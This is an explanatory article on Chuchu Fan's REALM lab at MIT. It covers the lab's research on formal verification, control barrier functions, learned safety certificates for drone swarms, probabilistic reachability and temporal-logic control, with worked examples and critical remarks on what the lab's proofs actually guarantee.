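# Chuchu Fan's REALM Lab at MIT: Research, Students and Influence

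## What is REALM, and what does it set out to prove?

The Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab at MIT (REALM) is Chuchu Fan's research group in the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The group designs controllers, the programs that turn a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors, and looks for mathematical proof that a drone, car or spacecraft under such a controller will stay safe. Many of the controllers are neural networks trained on data, which makes the proof much harder. On its recruiting page, *Prospective Members*, the group sums up its interests in two questions: how to know whether an autonomous system will accomplish its mission safely, and how to use safety considerations to design better systems.

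### Fan's route to MIT

Fan studied in the Department of Automation at Tsinghua University, according to MIT Professional Education's *Chuchu Fan*, and graduated in 2013. She joined Sayan Mitra's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that year and stayed for six years, according to Roehrs (2020) in *CSL alum ChuChu Fan wins PhD Thesis Award*. Mitra was her doctoral adviser, and the university's record for the dissertation lists him as both director of research and committee chair. He told Roehrs that after they sketched an idea on the whiteboard, Fan would return within a week with a proof that it worked or, more often, a counterexample.

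Fan then spent a postdoctoral year at the California Institute of Technology in 2019–2020 before moving to MIT, and is now an associate professor there without tenure. MIT AeroAstro's website lists Fan as one of MIT Technology Review's innovators under 35 (2021) and as the recipient of a National Science Foundation CAREER award and an Air Force young investigator award (both 2023), and the Navy equivalent (2025). Fan's best-known prize, which came before these, was for the dissertation.

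### Proofs from simulation data

Formal methods are mathematical techniques that prove a system meets a stated requirement, instead of testing it on examples. In the dissertation *Formal methods for safe autonomy*, Fan (2019) argued that these methods could give trustworthy assurance even for products as messy as real autonomous systems. For typical models of these systems, the verification problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so Fan worked with approximations.

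The central object is the reachable set, all the states a system can get to from given starting states. It usually can't be computed exactly, but a somewhat larger set that contains it is enough to prove safety, because if the larger set contains no collision, neither does the true one. If the larger set does touch an obstacle, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from the looseness of the approximation. One of the dissertation's contributions is therefore an algorithm that handles general nonlinear models and produces approximations that are, in a local sense, as tight as possible.

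*Data-Driven Safety Verification of Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fan and Mitra, 2019) describes the general approach as using execution data together with models. It begins with a simulation from one starting state. A sensitivity bound then limits how far trajectories from nearby states can drift from the simulated one. For example, if the drift never exceeds three times the initial separation, a tube of radius 0.3 m around the simulation contains every trajectory that starts within 0.1 m of the simulation's starting state. Repeating this until the whole starting set is covered lets a finite number of simulations account for infinitely many possible runs.

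When the equations are unavailable, the sensitivity bound can be learned from simulations. For example, a carmaker may have a simulator for a vehicle's motion that outsiders can run but not inspect, along with an explicit chart of when the vehicle switches between modes such as cruising and braking. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, built a verification tool for this combination. It learns the sensitivity from simulated trajectories and uses the result to compute reachable sets over a limited time. It can then extend conclusions about short sequences of mode switches to longer ones. The team applied it to automatic emergency braking, lane merging, overtaking and powertrain control. Because the bound is learned, the guarantee is probabilistic. It holds with high confidence, but there is a small chance that the bound is wrong for some trajectories.

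The Association for Computing Machinery gave the dissertation its 2020 Doctoral Dissertation Award. ACM's citation, *Chuchu Fan*, credits Fan with the first data-driven algorithms for verifying nonlinear hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, over a bounded time, and stresses that the methods worked at industrial scale. Fan's abstract mentions a suite of Toyota engine control models that no one had verified before. The sensitivity technique earned a patent, and a startup formed at Illinois to sell it. Fan was the first Illinois PhD graduate to win the award (Ormond, 2021, *Illinois ECE graduate receives prestigious ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award*).

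### Controllers that arrive with a proof

Verification checks a finished controller, while synthesis builds one that is correct from the start. Two papers Fan wrote with Mitra around the time she moved to MIT address synthesis for reach-avoid requirements, under which a system must reach its goal from any permitted starting state without hitting anything on the way.

*Fast and Guaranteed Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Vehicle Models* (Fan, Miller and Mitra, 2020) divides the work between an engineer and an algorithm. The engineer supplies a tracking controller, which steers the vehicle towards a moving reference point. The algorithm chooses the path of that point, a chain of straight segments. A car cannot follow such a path exactly because it cannot turn on the spot at a corner. But if the car is known to stay within a certain distance of any such path, the algorithm can enlarge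 every obstacle by that distance, shrink the goal to match and search for straight segments through the remaining space. The search involves only linear inequalities, which standard solvers handle quickly.

The upper limit comes from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its target, much as friction drains a pendulum's energy until it hangs still. The paper uses a slightly weaker version, a function V of the tracking error that is zero when the error is zero, is never negative, and never increases as the vehicle moves. If V starts below some level, it stays below it, so the error stays bounded too. At corners, however, the reference heading jumps, and V can jump with it. For the paper's car model, the vehicle's distance from the i-th segment is at most √(ℓ² + 4i/k₂), where ℓ is the initial position error and k₂ is a controller setting. For example, with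 ℓ = 0.2 m and k₂ = 100, the car stays within 0.28 m of the first segment and 0.45 m of the fourth, so paths with many corners need wide margins. When no path fits, the algorithm splits the starting set into smaller pieces and tries each separately.

The resulting tool, FACTEST, solved sixteen test problems with up to 22 obstacles, fourteen of them in under a second and the slowest in 1.6 seconds. On one problem it took 1.541 seconds, while two older tools, SCOTS and Pessoa, took 513 and 14,044 seconds. Both older tools divide the space of possible states into a finite grid. The comparison somewhat favors FACTEST, because the older tools' times come from an earlier publication and FACTEST is given the tracking controller and its Lyapunov function in advance. Fan, Miller and Mitra acknowledged this and listed automating the construction of the controller and function as future work.

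For linear systems, whose equations are much simpler, a textbook method already produces the tracking controller. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2021) used it in *Controller Synthesis for Linear System With Reach-Avoid Specifications* to enclose the reachable states in ellipsoids around the reference path, allowing for bounded disturbances. The size and shape of the ellipsoids do not depend on the path, so the algorithm can again plan the path separately. The paper reports that, on most of its ten benchmarks, the new version of the team's tool, RealSyn, ran 2 to 150 times faster than the first. It was 2 to 80 times faster than SMC, a competing method from other researchers. It found a controller for every benchmark within two minutes, including one for a platoon of ten vehicles with 20 state variables.

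Fan brought to MIT the separation of planning from tracking and the use of simulated runs to build proofs. Her connection with Mitra's group also lasted. Mitra supervised Dawei Sun's thesis, *Certifiable synthesis and analysis for autonomy* (2023), and Sun was the first author of a 2020 paper with Fan on learning controllers together with their proofs. That paper aimed to remove FACTEST's need for a person to supply the Lyapunov function.

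### Safety certificates

A safety certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system stays safe or stable, provided certain conditions hold at every required state. Checking those conditions establishes this for all future motion without having to compute where the system will go. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey from the lab, lists three common types. Lyapunov functions prove stability, barrier functions prove safety, and contraction metrics show that trajectories with different starting points converge.

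The type that matters most for REALM's safety work is the control barrier function (CBF), for which Ames, Coogan, Egerstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard treatment. A CBF, usually written h, is non-negative on a set of safe states and limits how fast a controller may approach that set's edge. Take a system whose state x changes according to x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes the motion without any command and g(x)u the effect of the command u. At every state in the safe set, some allowed u must keep

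dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h is large, and the condition lets it fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, and h may not fall at all.

For example, suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and must stay at least 0.5 m away. Its distance from the wall is d metres, and the controller directly sets its speed, v. If h = d − 0.5 and α(h) = h, then dh/dt = −v because d shrinks at rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The speed limit is therefore 1.5 m/s at a distance of 2 m, 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m, and zero at 0.5 m. A robot that starts at 2 m and always drives at the limit is about 7 cm short of the boundary after three seconds, and it never crosses.

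The same inequality can serve as a safety filter, a component that changes a proposed control action only as much as needed to keep the system safe. At a distance of 2 m, for example, the filter leaves a planner's command of 1 m/s unchanged but reduces a command of 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s. The planner can be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands, because safety depends on the filter.

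All of this depends on a valid h, and small changes to the problem can make h invalid. For example, real motors come closer to setting a robot's acceleration than its speed. If the controller sets acceleration, a robot 0.6 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s still has a positive d − 0.5, but it cannot brake in time. The function therefore has to include the stopping distance. If the maximum braking deceleration is a, a suitable choice is h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a). With a = 2 m/s², a robot moving at 2 m/s must be at least 1.5 m from the wall.

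A formula can still work for one robot and one wall. A drone's controller has to account for position, velocity, tilt, rotation, motor limits and perhaps other drones nearby, and avoiding one obstacle may push the drone towards the next. Guessing a function that leaves a permitted command available in every such state takes skill and luck. Brute force soon becomes impractical too, since a table with 100 values for each of six state variables has a trillion entries. Traditional methods include solving partial differential equations for a Lyapunov function, but Fan, Qin and colleagues say that neither a control Lyapunov function nor a CBF is easy to find for a given system. This difficulty makes it appealing to train a neural network to be the certificate, although conditions that hold at the training samples may fail between them.

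### The programme and the public case for it

MIT REALM's *Our Research* page lists four themes. One is certified learning for control, which aims to make learned controllers safer and to produce certificates from data. Another is automated testing, verification and design optimization, which helps engineers find and fix unexpected failures. A third is safe human-robot interaction and planning. The fourth is human-machine interaction through large language models, which the group combines with symbolic computation for tasks such as drone flight and travel planning.

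In MIT's *Designing Safe and Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2023), a profile of her work, Fan attributes the failures of learning-based systems to their limited ability to cope with new data and their lack of formal guarantees. Her proposed remedy is to "give every machine learning algorithm a proof." This overstates what the lab produces, since learned certificates can fail, and it reads better as an aim. The profile cites Intel as a precedent. The company invested heavily in formal methods after a division error in its Pentium processor, discovered in 1994, cost it $475 million. The comparison is limited because a chip's designers have a complete description of its logic, whereas a robot's engineers must also model the world around it. The profile also mentions a partnership with Ford on predicting collisions, and a NASA-sponsored roadmap for verifying autonomous systems through 2045, with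 Boeing and General Electric's aviation business among the collaborators.

Fan's more recent article in the trade magazine Machine Design, *In Robotics Adoption, Safety Is Just as Important as Capability*, is more cautious and says less about proof. She distinguishes three kinds of safety: functional safety, meaning hard limits that keep a robot from harming people or property; behavioural safety, meaning predictability; and system-level safety, meaning estimates of how often failures will happen and what they will cost. Barrier functions fall under functional safety, where she writes that many companies still struggle to enforce guarantees in real systems despite progress in theory. The obstacle to system-level safety is a shortage of data, because robots have spent so little time among people. Running robots repeatedly to catch rare failures is expensive and may still miss them. Fan writes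 that regulators and insurers will not approve a robot until someone has quantified its risks. She does not discuss what the rules should be, and the risks she describes are those of robots working around people.

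## How do its learned safety certificates work, and what do they guarantee?

Since 2021 the lab has applied neural certificates, which a network learns from sampled states, to groups of a thousand simulated drones and to a simulated fighter jet. Its theorems have also become more general, but they all assume that the certificate is valid everywhere.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

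*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers groups of agents, which are drones or other machines that each choose their own actions. Each agent uses two neural networks. One computes a barrier value h from the agent's state and what it observes nearby, and the other computes the action. Neither network needs a view of the whole group, so copies of the same pair can run on any number of identical agents.

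Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss, which is the sum of four penalties. The first applies when h is not clearly positive at a safe state, and the second when h is not clearly negative at a dangerous one. The third applies when the controller's action makes h fall faster than the CBF condition allows. The fourth applies when the controller strays from a simpler one that heads for the goal. Suppose α(h) = h, and at a sampled state h is 0.4 and the chosen action makes h fall by 0.6 per second. The condition allows a fall of 0.4 per second, so the third penalty is 0.2 plus a small margin. Training can remove this penalty by reshaping h or by changing the action, which is why the two networks learn together.

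With 1,024 drones, the method reached a safety rate of 99.5 to 99.6% when the drones corrected their actions during flight, and about 97% when they did not. These figures are averages over time, so a drone that spends one step in a hundred in a collision counts as 99% safe. The lab's later papers use a stricter measure, the share of agents that avoid every collision during a test run, under which the same drone would count as a failure. Qin and colleagues say they cannot guarantee 100% safety.

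A barrier function does not guide a machine to its goal. Pairing it with a separate Lyapunov function can end in deadlock, when no safe action moves the machine closer. To address this, Dawson, Qin, Gao and Fan introduced a single function in 2021 that certifies both safety and stability and tolerates uncertainty in the machine's model. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* explains why the function is robust. For a given state and action, the certificate's condition varies linearly with the uncertain quantity, so if it holds at both extremes, it also holds in between. In the survey's car example, training on the hardest left and right turns therefore covers the gentler ones. The resulting controller looks only one step ahead and ran at least ten times as fast as robust model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans many steps ahead while allowing for disturbances.

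### One certificate for a group of any size

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) report in *GCBF+* that the 2021 barrier function had two weaknesses in dense traffic. It treated other agents like obstacles, even though agents also take evasive action. Its training also didn't account for neighbours entering or leaving range, so it could misjudge how fast h was changing. The lab's remedy was the graph control barrier function (GCBF), a CBF computed for each agent from the neighbours and obstacles it can sense, so the same function can be applied to groups of any size. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) introduced it in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* and trained it on 16 agents. In groups of over 1,000, more than half of the agents still reached their goals without a collision, while competing methods failed completely. However, that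 paper's theorem covered only a fixed number of agents.

GCBF+ removes this limit. It describes the scene as a graph whose nodes are the agents and the points where the laser beams of their lidar sensors hit obstacles. Each agent receives an edge from every node within its sensing radius R, and the edge carries information such as relative position and velocity. A graph neural network turns each edge into a list of numbers, multiplies each list by a weight between 0 and 1, adds the lists together and converts the sum into h. A second network of the same design produces the action. Because the sum can have any number of terms, both networks work however many neighbours an agent has.

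The definition of a GCBF adds two requirements to the usual CBF condition. An object at distance R must not affect h, and small movements of that object must not affect it either. As a result, h changes smoothly when a neighbour enters or leaves the sensing range.

The safety theorem assumes that h is a valid GCBF and that no agent is in a collision when h is non-negative for all of them. If h starts non-negative for every agent in a group and every agent's action satisfies the condition, the group never has a collision, however many agents it contains. The proof divides time into intervals during which no agent's neighbours change. Within each interval, the ordinary CBF argument shows that h stays non-negative. Because h does not jump between intervals, it is still non-negative when the next one begins, and the same argument applies. The result holds for any number of agents because each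 has a physical size, which limits how many can fit inside one sensing radius without touching.

A trained network meets the two extra requirements only approximately. Zhang and colleagues rely on the weights fading to zero as a neighbour approaches distance R, and their plots show this happening without any penalty to encourage it. But the weights come from a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero.

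#### Labels and losses

Training h requires examples of safe and unsafe states. A state without a collision is not necessarily safe, since the agent may be moving too fast to stop. GCBF+ therefore runs the current controller forward from each state, for 32 steps (about one second) in most of its test environments. It labels the state safe if the agent avoids collisions throughout, labels it unsafe if the agent is already in collision, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Cutting the look-ahead to four steps lowered the safety rate, which suggests that good labels contribute to the method's success.

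The penalties on h resemble those of 2021, but the penalty on the controller is new. Earlier versions penalized the controller for deviating from a simple one that headed for the goal and ignored collisions. This conflicted with the safety penalties, and engineers had to tune the balance. GCBF+ first passes the simple controller's commands through a safety filter built from the current h, then trains the network to imitate the filtered commands. This removes the conflict, and the loss can in principle fall to zero. The filter solves one optimization problem for all agents at once, which would be too slow for large groups in flight, but it runs only during training. Afterwards, each agent carries a 1.5 MB controller and acts on local information.

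#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues trained on 8 agents and 8 obstacles, which took about three hours on one graphics card, and tested on up to 1,024 agents. They used five simulated environments, from simple points to a full model of the Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, and averaged 96 runs for each setting. They compared their method with the first GCBF, MPC, hand-written CBFs and InforMARL, which is based on reinforcement learning (RL). RL trains a controller by trial and error to obtain a high reward or a low penalty.

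GCBF+ had its clearest lead on the harder models. Its success rate, the share of agents that reach their goals without colliding, was 44% higher than InforMARL's for cars and 45% higher for Crazyflies. The centralized hand-written CBFs became too slow beyond 32 agents. The decentralized ones could be made about as safe as GCBF+, but many of their agents then failed to reach their goals. In the simpler environments, more than 98% of GCBF+ agents succeeded with 128 obstacles and either 256 or 1,024 agents.

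The last result is less surprising than the number of agents suggests, because each agent saw roughly the neighbourhood it had trained on. In two dimensions, training used 0.5 agents per unit of area, and the obstacle tests used one. A separate test without obstacles used up to 16 agents per unit of area. The paper claims a safety rate of over 80% for more than 1,000 agents. At exactly 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents would collide. Crowding also caused deadlocks, so fewer GCBF+ agents arrived as density rose. Nearly all InforMARL agents arrived, but with more collisions. Agents that did arrive could take a long time. In one test with 1,024 agents, about 90% arrived within ten times the steps that the simple controller needed.

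In one comparison in the paper's appendix, an older method was safer than the learned one. Researchers had already written a CBF for agents whose controller sets acceleration directly. It respects acceleration limits, uses full braking as a fallback, and had a safety rate close to 100%. However, it works only for that simple model, and it was so cautious that few agents reached their goals.

The lab also flew real Crazyflie drones. Six drones swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision, and did so around large obstacles in 8 more. The 32 collision-free trials are encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 9% per trial, at 95% confidence. In other flights, a person moved an obstacle among the drones, or four drones landed on moving ground robots. The drones had no lidar, so the team simulated lidar readings from the drones' positions. A laptop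 ran the controllers and sent commands by radio.

### Barrier functions from the worst future violation

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that MIT runs for the US government, helped fund GCBF+ through a programme on safety in aerobatic flight. Its staff also wrote papers with REALM. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) has seven authors, three of whom worked at Lincoln Laboratory (Zachary Serlin, Makai Mann and Jake Gonzales).

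Their paper tackles the labelling problem directly. If the labels call too many states safe, no valid CBF can agree with them. If they call too few safe, the filter blocks harmless actions. So and colleagues avoid labels by asking what an existing controller, π, would do. Let c(x) measure how badly state x violates the safety requirement, with positive values meaning unsafe. For each starting state x₀, define

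V(x₀) = the largest value of c(xₜ) at any time t ≥ 0 while π is in control.

If V is zero or less, the system stays safe forever under π. V cannot rise while π is in control, because it depends on the worst moment still ahead, and passing time only removes moments from consideration. Therefore −V satisfies the CBF condition, whichever controller is chosen as π.

In the example of the robot driving towards a wall, let π be "brake as hard as possible", with deceleration a. From distance d and speed v, the robot stops at distance d − v²/(2a) from the wall. It must stay 0.5 m away, so its worst violation is V = 0.5 − d + v²/(2a). Flipping the sign gives d − 0.5 − v²/(2a), the same function that took some thought to write by hand.

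No such formula exists for a drone or jet, so a network learns V from simulated runs. Each run provides a starting state, the worst violation during a short period and the state at the end. The training target is the larger of that violation and the network's own estimate for the end state. A network that outputs the same large number everywhere would also satisfy this equation, so training initially gives less weight to the distant future and gradually removes this discount.

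A filter built from the exact V keeps the system safe when it starts from any state where π was safe, even if the filter is applied to a different controller. It may also keep the system safe from more starting states, in which case the filtered controller can serve as the new π for another round. In a simulation of two drones avoiding a moving obstacle while staying in radio range, two rounds brought the share of unsafe states close to zero, 90% below the next best method. The team also tested the filter on a model of an F-16 jet with 16 state variables, against commands to dive into the ground. It kept the jet safe from a much larger set of starting states than competing filters did. They then flew two real drones with a walking robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, as the obstacle.

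All of this requires an accurate model of the machine. Errors in the model could make the filter unsafe, as So and colleagues warn. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) tries to make the filter robust by building it at runtime.

### Choosing a cost bound

A safety filter takes the task controller as given. RL can learn the task and safety together, but it needs a way to weigh them. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, multiplies safety violations by a factor λ, adds them to the objective that training minimizes, and raises λ while violations continue. If the requirement is zero violations, the total violation is never negative, so λ never decreases. A large λ makes training steps large and erratic.

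The lab's alternative is the epigraph form, which So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied to single machines, including a simulated F-16 in a narrow corridor. It introduces a cost bound z. Write J(π) for the cost of controller π and h(π) for its worst violation, again with positive values meaning unsafe. The inner problem is to find, for a given z, the controller that minimizes

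max{h(π), J(π) − z}.

A result of zero or less means that some controller is safe and has a cost of at most z. The outer problem is to find the smallest z for which this is true. For example, suppose one controller has cost 5 and violation 0.2, and another has cost 8 and violation −0.1. At z = 7, the first gives 0.2 and the second gives 1, so neither qualifies. At z = 8, the second gives 0, so the smallest z is 8. Because z is subtracted from the cost and is not used as a multiplier, a large z does not produce large training steps.

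*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams. Two of its five authors, Mitchell Black and Serlin, were at Lincoln Laboratory, and it won the student paper award at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference. Its main theoretical result is that each agent can solve the outer problem, the search for z, by itself during operation, because the team's worst violation is the largest of its members' worst violations. Training still happens centrally and prepares the controllers for a range of z values.

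The method was as safe as the most cautious competing method and performed as well as the most aggressive one on eight simulated tasks, using the same settings for all of them. On real Crazyflie drones, it completed two team tasks with no failures, while model predictive controllers got stuck or behaved unsafely. In one of these tasks, two drones had to keep a moving target in view, and they learned to take turns, each watching the target when it was on that drone's side.

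Two related papers relax other assumptions. DGPPO (2025), by Zhang, So, Black and Fan, combines a GCBF with RL, so it doesn't need a goal-seeking controller supplied in advance. In 2026, So and colleagues studied "avoid problems" of unknown feasibility, in which nobody knows beforehand which starting states allow a controller to stay safe.

### How much of this is proof?

The theorems are proven, but they assume that h is a valid certificate, which training does not establish. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* explains that even a training loss of zero is only statistical evidence, because the conditions may fail between samples. Likewise, So and colleagues write that they can claim no safety guarantee for their learned filter without verification. The survey's introduction is less careful, describing the 2021 work on 1,000 agents as "provably safe", a stronger claim than Qin and colleagues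 made for it.

The survey describes three ways to try to verify a network after training. The one that needs the least computation is to test many random states and use statistics to bound how often the conditions fail elsewhere. This leaves some probability of error, and the bounds tend to be loose.

A more rigorous method uses a limit on how quickly the conditions can change between states. If the conditions hold by a large enough margin at every point of a fine grid, they must also hold between the points. But the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 50 points per variable, a system with four state variables needs 6.25 million checks. The Crazyflie model has twelve and would need more than 10²⁰ checks, before counting any neighbours.

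The remaining method uses a solver that either proves the network meets the conditions or returns a state where it fails them, which can then be used in training. The solver's running time typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In 2022 the survey reported demonstrations on certificates of 16 and 30 neurons, and a limit of about 200 for more advanced tools. Those figures are old and shouldn't be taken as current limits. Still, the GCBF+ certificate has nearly 1,800 hidden neurons, and the GCBF+ paper describes formal verification of its networks as "difficult, if not impossible". More recent evidence for such methods still comes largely from tests. For instance, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports zero violations on standard benchmarks, which is a strong result but little evidence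 of safety in states the benchmarks never reach.

Even a verified certificate would prove safety only for a model of the system. The drones that swapped places used a controller trained on a model in which acceleration commands take effect instantly, and they relied on separate onboard software to make the real aircraft follow that model.

The lab answers the objection by arguing that an unverified certificate can still be useful because it gives the controller something to learn from. The steady gains in simulation support this. The survey also proposes a monitor that checks, as the machine moves, whether h is changing as the condition requires. If it isn't, the certificate no longer guarantees safety, and the machine should switch to a fail-safe mode.

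This is a sensible but partial precaution. The monitor can detect that h is falling too fast, but not that h is positive in a dangerous state, because the condition may still hold there. It also needs a fail-safe mode that works from wherever the alarm goes off. A drone with room around it can stop and hover, but an F-16 near the ground needs some other fallback controller, and finding the states from which such a controller remains safe is much the same problem that the certificate was meant to solve.

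## What did the lab add on risk, timed tasks and language models?

A safety certificate can show that a machine will never enter an unsafe state, but it doesn't give the probability of a collision when one can't be ruled out. A barrier function on its own also doesn't account for deadlines. The lab has worked on both problems, and since 2023 it has also used language models to translate plain-English requests into problems a solver can handle.

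### Collisions with a probability attached

Worst-case verification treats all reachable states alike. It classes a system as unsafe if any part of the reachable set touches an obstacle, even if the machine would end up there only once in a million runs. A planner that rejects every route classed as unsafe may find none it can use and stop. In *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict how probability spreads over the reachable set. Yue Meng was at REALM, and two co-authors, Zeng Qiu and Md Tawhid Bin Waez, worked at Ford, which helped pay for the research. The NASA University Leadership Initiative, which funds a team of universities and companies working on trustworthy machine learning for aviation, also contributed funding.

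The method treats the possible states as a cloud of points and tracks where the cloud thins or thickens. Write ρ(x, t) for the density of the cloud at state x and time t. If the state changes according to x′ = f(x), with the controller's choices already included in f, no point appears or vanishes. The density then obeys the Liouville equation, a conservation law from classical mechanics:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρf) = 0.

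The second term is the net flow out of a small region around x. Along a single trajectory that starts at x₀, the equation reduces to a product, ρ = ρ₀(x₀) × G(x₀, t), where ρ₀ is the starting density and

G(x₀, t) = exp(−∫ ∇·f dτ),

with the integral running along the trajectory from time 0 to t. G is above 1 where trajectories have bunched together and below 1 where they have spread apart.

Suppose a car's controller corrects its sideways offset from the lane centre at the rate x′ = −x. Then ∇·f = −1 and G = eᵗ. If the car is equally likely to start anywhere within 1 m of the centre, the starting density is 0.5 per metre. After one second, the car is within 0.37 m of the centre, and the density is 1.36 per metre. If an obstacle occupies everything more than 0.35 m to the left, a worst-case analysis shows that a collision is possible, and the density gives a probability of about 2.4%.

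G depends on the machine's motion and not on ρ₀, so a network that has learned G works for any starting distribution. The team simulated 10,000 trajectories for each of ten test systems and used 80% of them for training. The network takes a starting state and a time, and outputs the later state and G. The loss is the error in the predicted state plus the amount by which G violates the Liouville equation, so training needs no measured densities. If a simulator's equations of motion are hidden, the team estimates ∇·f by changing the state slightly and observing how the motion changes.

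To test the network, Meng and colleagues solved the equations numerically and compared the densities. The network consistently beat the rival methods. On the systems with seven or more state variables, which included a simulated F-16 and a platoon of eight cars, its error was 30% to 99.9% lower than that of kernel density estimation, which smooths a cloud of simulated points. The results also show how cautious worst-case analysis can be. In several systems, more than 90% of the states were in less than 10% of the volume the states spanned. On one oscillator, the reachable set from Fan's earlier tool DryVR grew from about twice that volume to more than five times.

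Computing a collision probability requires the density over a whole region. Because the network is piecewise linear, an existing tool can divide the set of starting states into polyhedra on which the network is exactly linear, and find the lowest and highest density in each. Adding up the pieces that overlap an obstacle bounds the collision probability. For a ground robot passing an obstacle, the bound fell from 4.2% to 0.00035% as uncertainty about its starting position and speed shrank. A worst-case tool would have reported a possible collision in both cases. The bounds are exact for the network, which only approximates the robot. The polyhedron tool worked on only four of the ten systems, none with more than five state variables.

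#### Planning around the risk

Meng, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States*, used the densities to plan routes. They replaced the polyhedra with sampled states and interpolated between them, which works with more variables. The planner divides a reference path into segments and estimates the collision risk. If the risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, it tries small changes to the commands until it finds an acceptable segment, then plans the rest of the route from there.

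The team tested this on a simulated car and hovercraft, each in 20 random obstacle courses. For the car, the planner found a route 94% of the time, with a collision rate of 0.0025%. A planner that kept a fixed distance from obstacles found a route 88% of the time and collided five times as often. When the car followed its original path without replanning, it reached the goal slightly more often, but its collision rate was thousands of times higher.

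The paper claims to need less than a hundredth of the usual samples, not counting those used for training. When the true collision probability was about 1 in 20,000, plain simulation needed 64,000 runs for a meaningful estimate, while the new method needed 500 sampled states. But the team had already trained the network on 40,000 simulated trajectories, so the method reduces the total only when one network is reused across many situations. A risk estimate also took about two seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 30 m. *Density Planner* (Lützow, Meng and colleagues, 2022) extended density-based planning to moving obstacles.

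Meng and colleagues published the 2022 planner at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in Pasadena. The day before the symposium opened, Boeing hosted a workshop in El Segundo on the NASA-sponsored roadmap for verifying autonomous aircraft through 2045. Fan led MIT's part of that project and moderated the workshop's session on safety between people and autonomous systems, according to Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* (2022). The project's tasks included determining whether current testing is good enough for machine-learned components and where certification standards for aircraft software fall short. It produced a NASA report written with Boeing, Collins, General Electric and three universities, according to the Center for Autonomy's *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*. The report is a planning document that describes the open problems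 and proposes a research path.

### Failure search and a fusion experiment

A risk estimate depends on which situations it considers. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) presents a tool that simulates the complete system, including its cameras, and searches for environmental conditions under which the system is likely to fail. If the simulator is differentiable, the tool uses gradients to find small changes in those conditions that would make the outcome worse. A second version of the algorithm works without gradients. The tool then adjusts the design and the controller to withstand the failures it has found. In hardware experiments, these repairs made control policies five times as robust. The search can't prove that a system is safe, because it may miss conditions that cause failure, and the simulator may leave out something a failure depends on.

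The lab has also worked on nuclear fusion. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and at the end of each pulse its operators must ramp the plasma current down without a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement that can damage the machine. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), which appeared in Nature Communications, reports experiments on a tokamak in Switzerland. The team built a model that combines simple physics with a neural network and trained it on 311 pulses, only five of them in the high-performance range that matters for a reactor. Ramp-downs designed with the model produced statistically significant improvements in the current and energy at the moment the plasma ended. In a further test, the team predicted the outcome before running the machine at a plasma current 20% above the baseline, and the pulse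 ended successfully. The extrapolation was small, but the team had very little relevant data and tested the model on a real machine.

### Requirements with deadlines

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements with timing, such as reaching A within ten seconds and always avoiding B. Its formulas combine measurements, such as distances, using "and", "or", "not" and the timed operators "eventually", "always" and "until". A robustness score measures how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it.

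Suppose a robot has three seconds to come within 1 m of a charger and must always stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. If c and w are its distances in metres from the charger and the wall, the formula is

eventually[0,3] (1 − c ≥ 0) and always[0,3] (w − 0.5 ≥ 0).

| Time (s) | c | 1 − c | w | w − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
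| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

"Eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment, so its score is the largest value of 1 − c, which is 0.4. "Always" requires it to hold at every moment, so its score is the smallest value of w − 0.5, which is 0.2. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores, giving 0.2. The robot therefore meets the requirement with 0.2 m to spare, a margin set by its distance from the wall after two seconds. If it had been 0.4 m from the wall then, the score would have been −0.1.

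Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, trained a network to raise this score. The network outputs commands for the next 10 to 25 time steps, and a model of the robot turns them into a trajectory. The loss is how far the trajectory's score falls below 0.5, which is 0.3 in the example. Smooth approximations replace the maxima and minima so that training can trace the shortfall back to the commands that caused it, here the ones that brought the robot close to the wall. A trajectory that scores above 0.5 adds nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the harder starting states. On a driving task, accuracy on new cases was 96% with a target of 0.5 and 79% with a target of zero.

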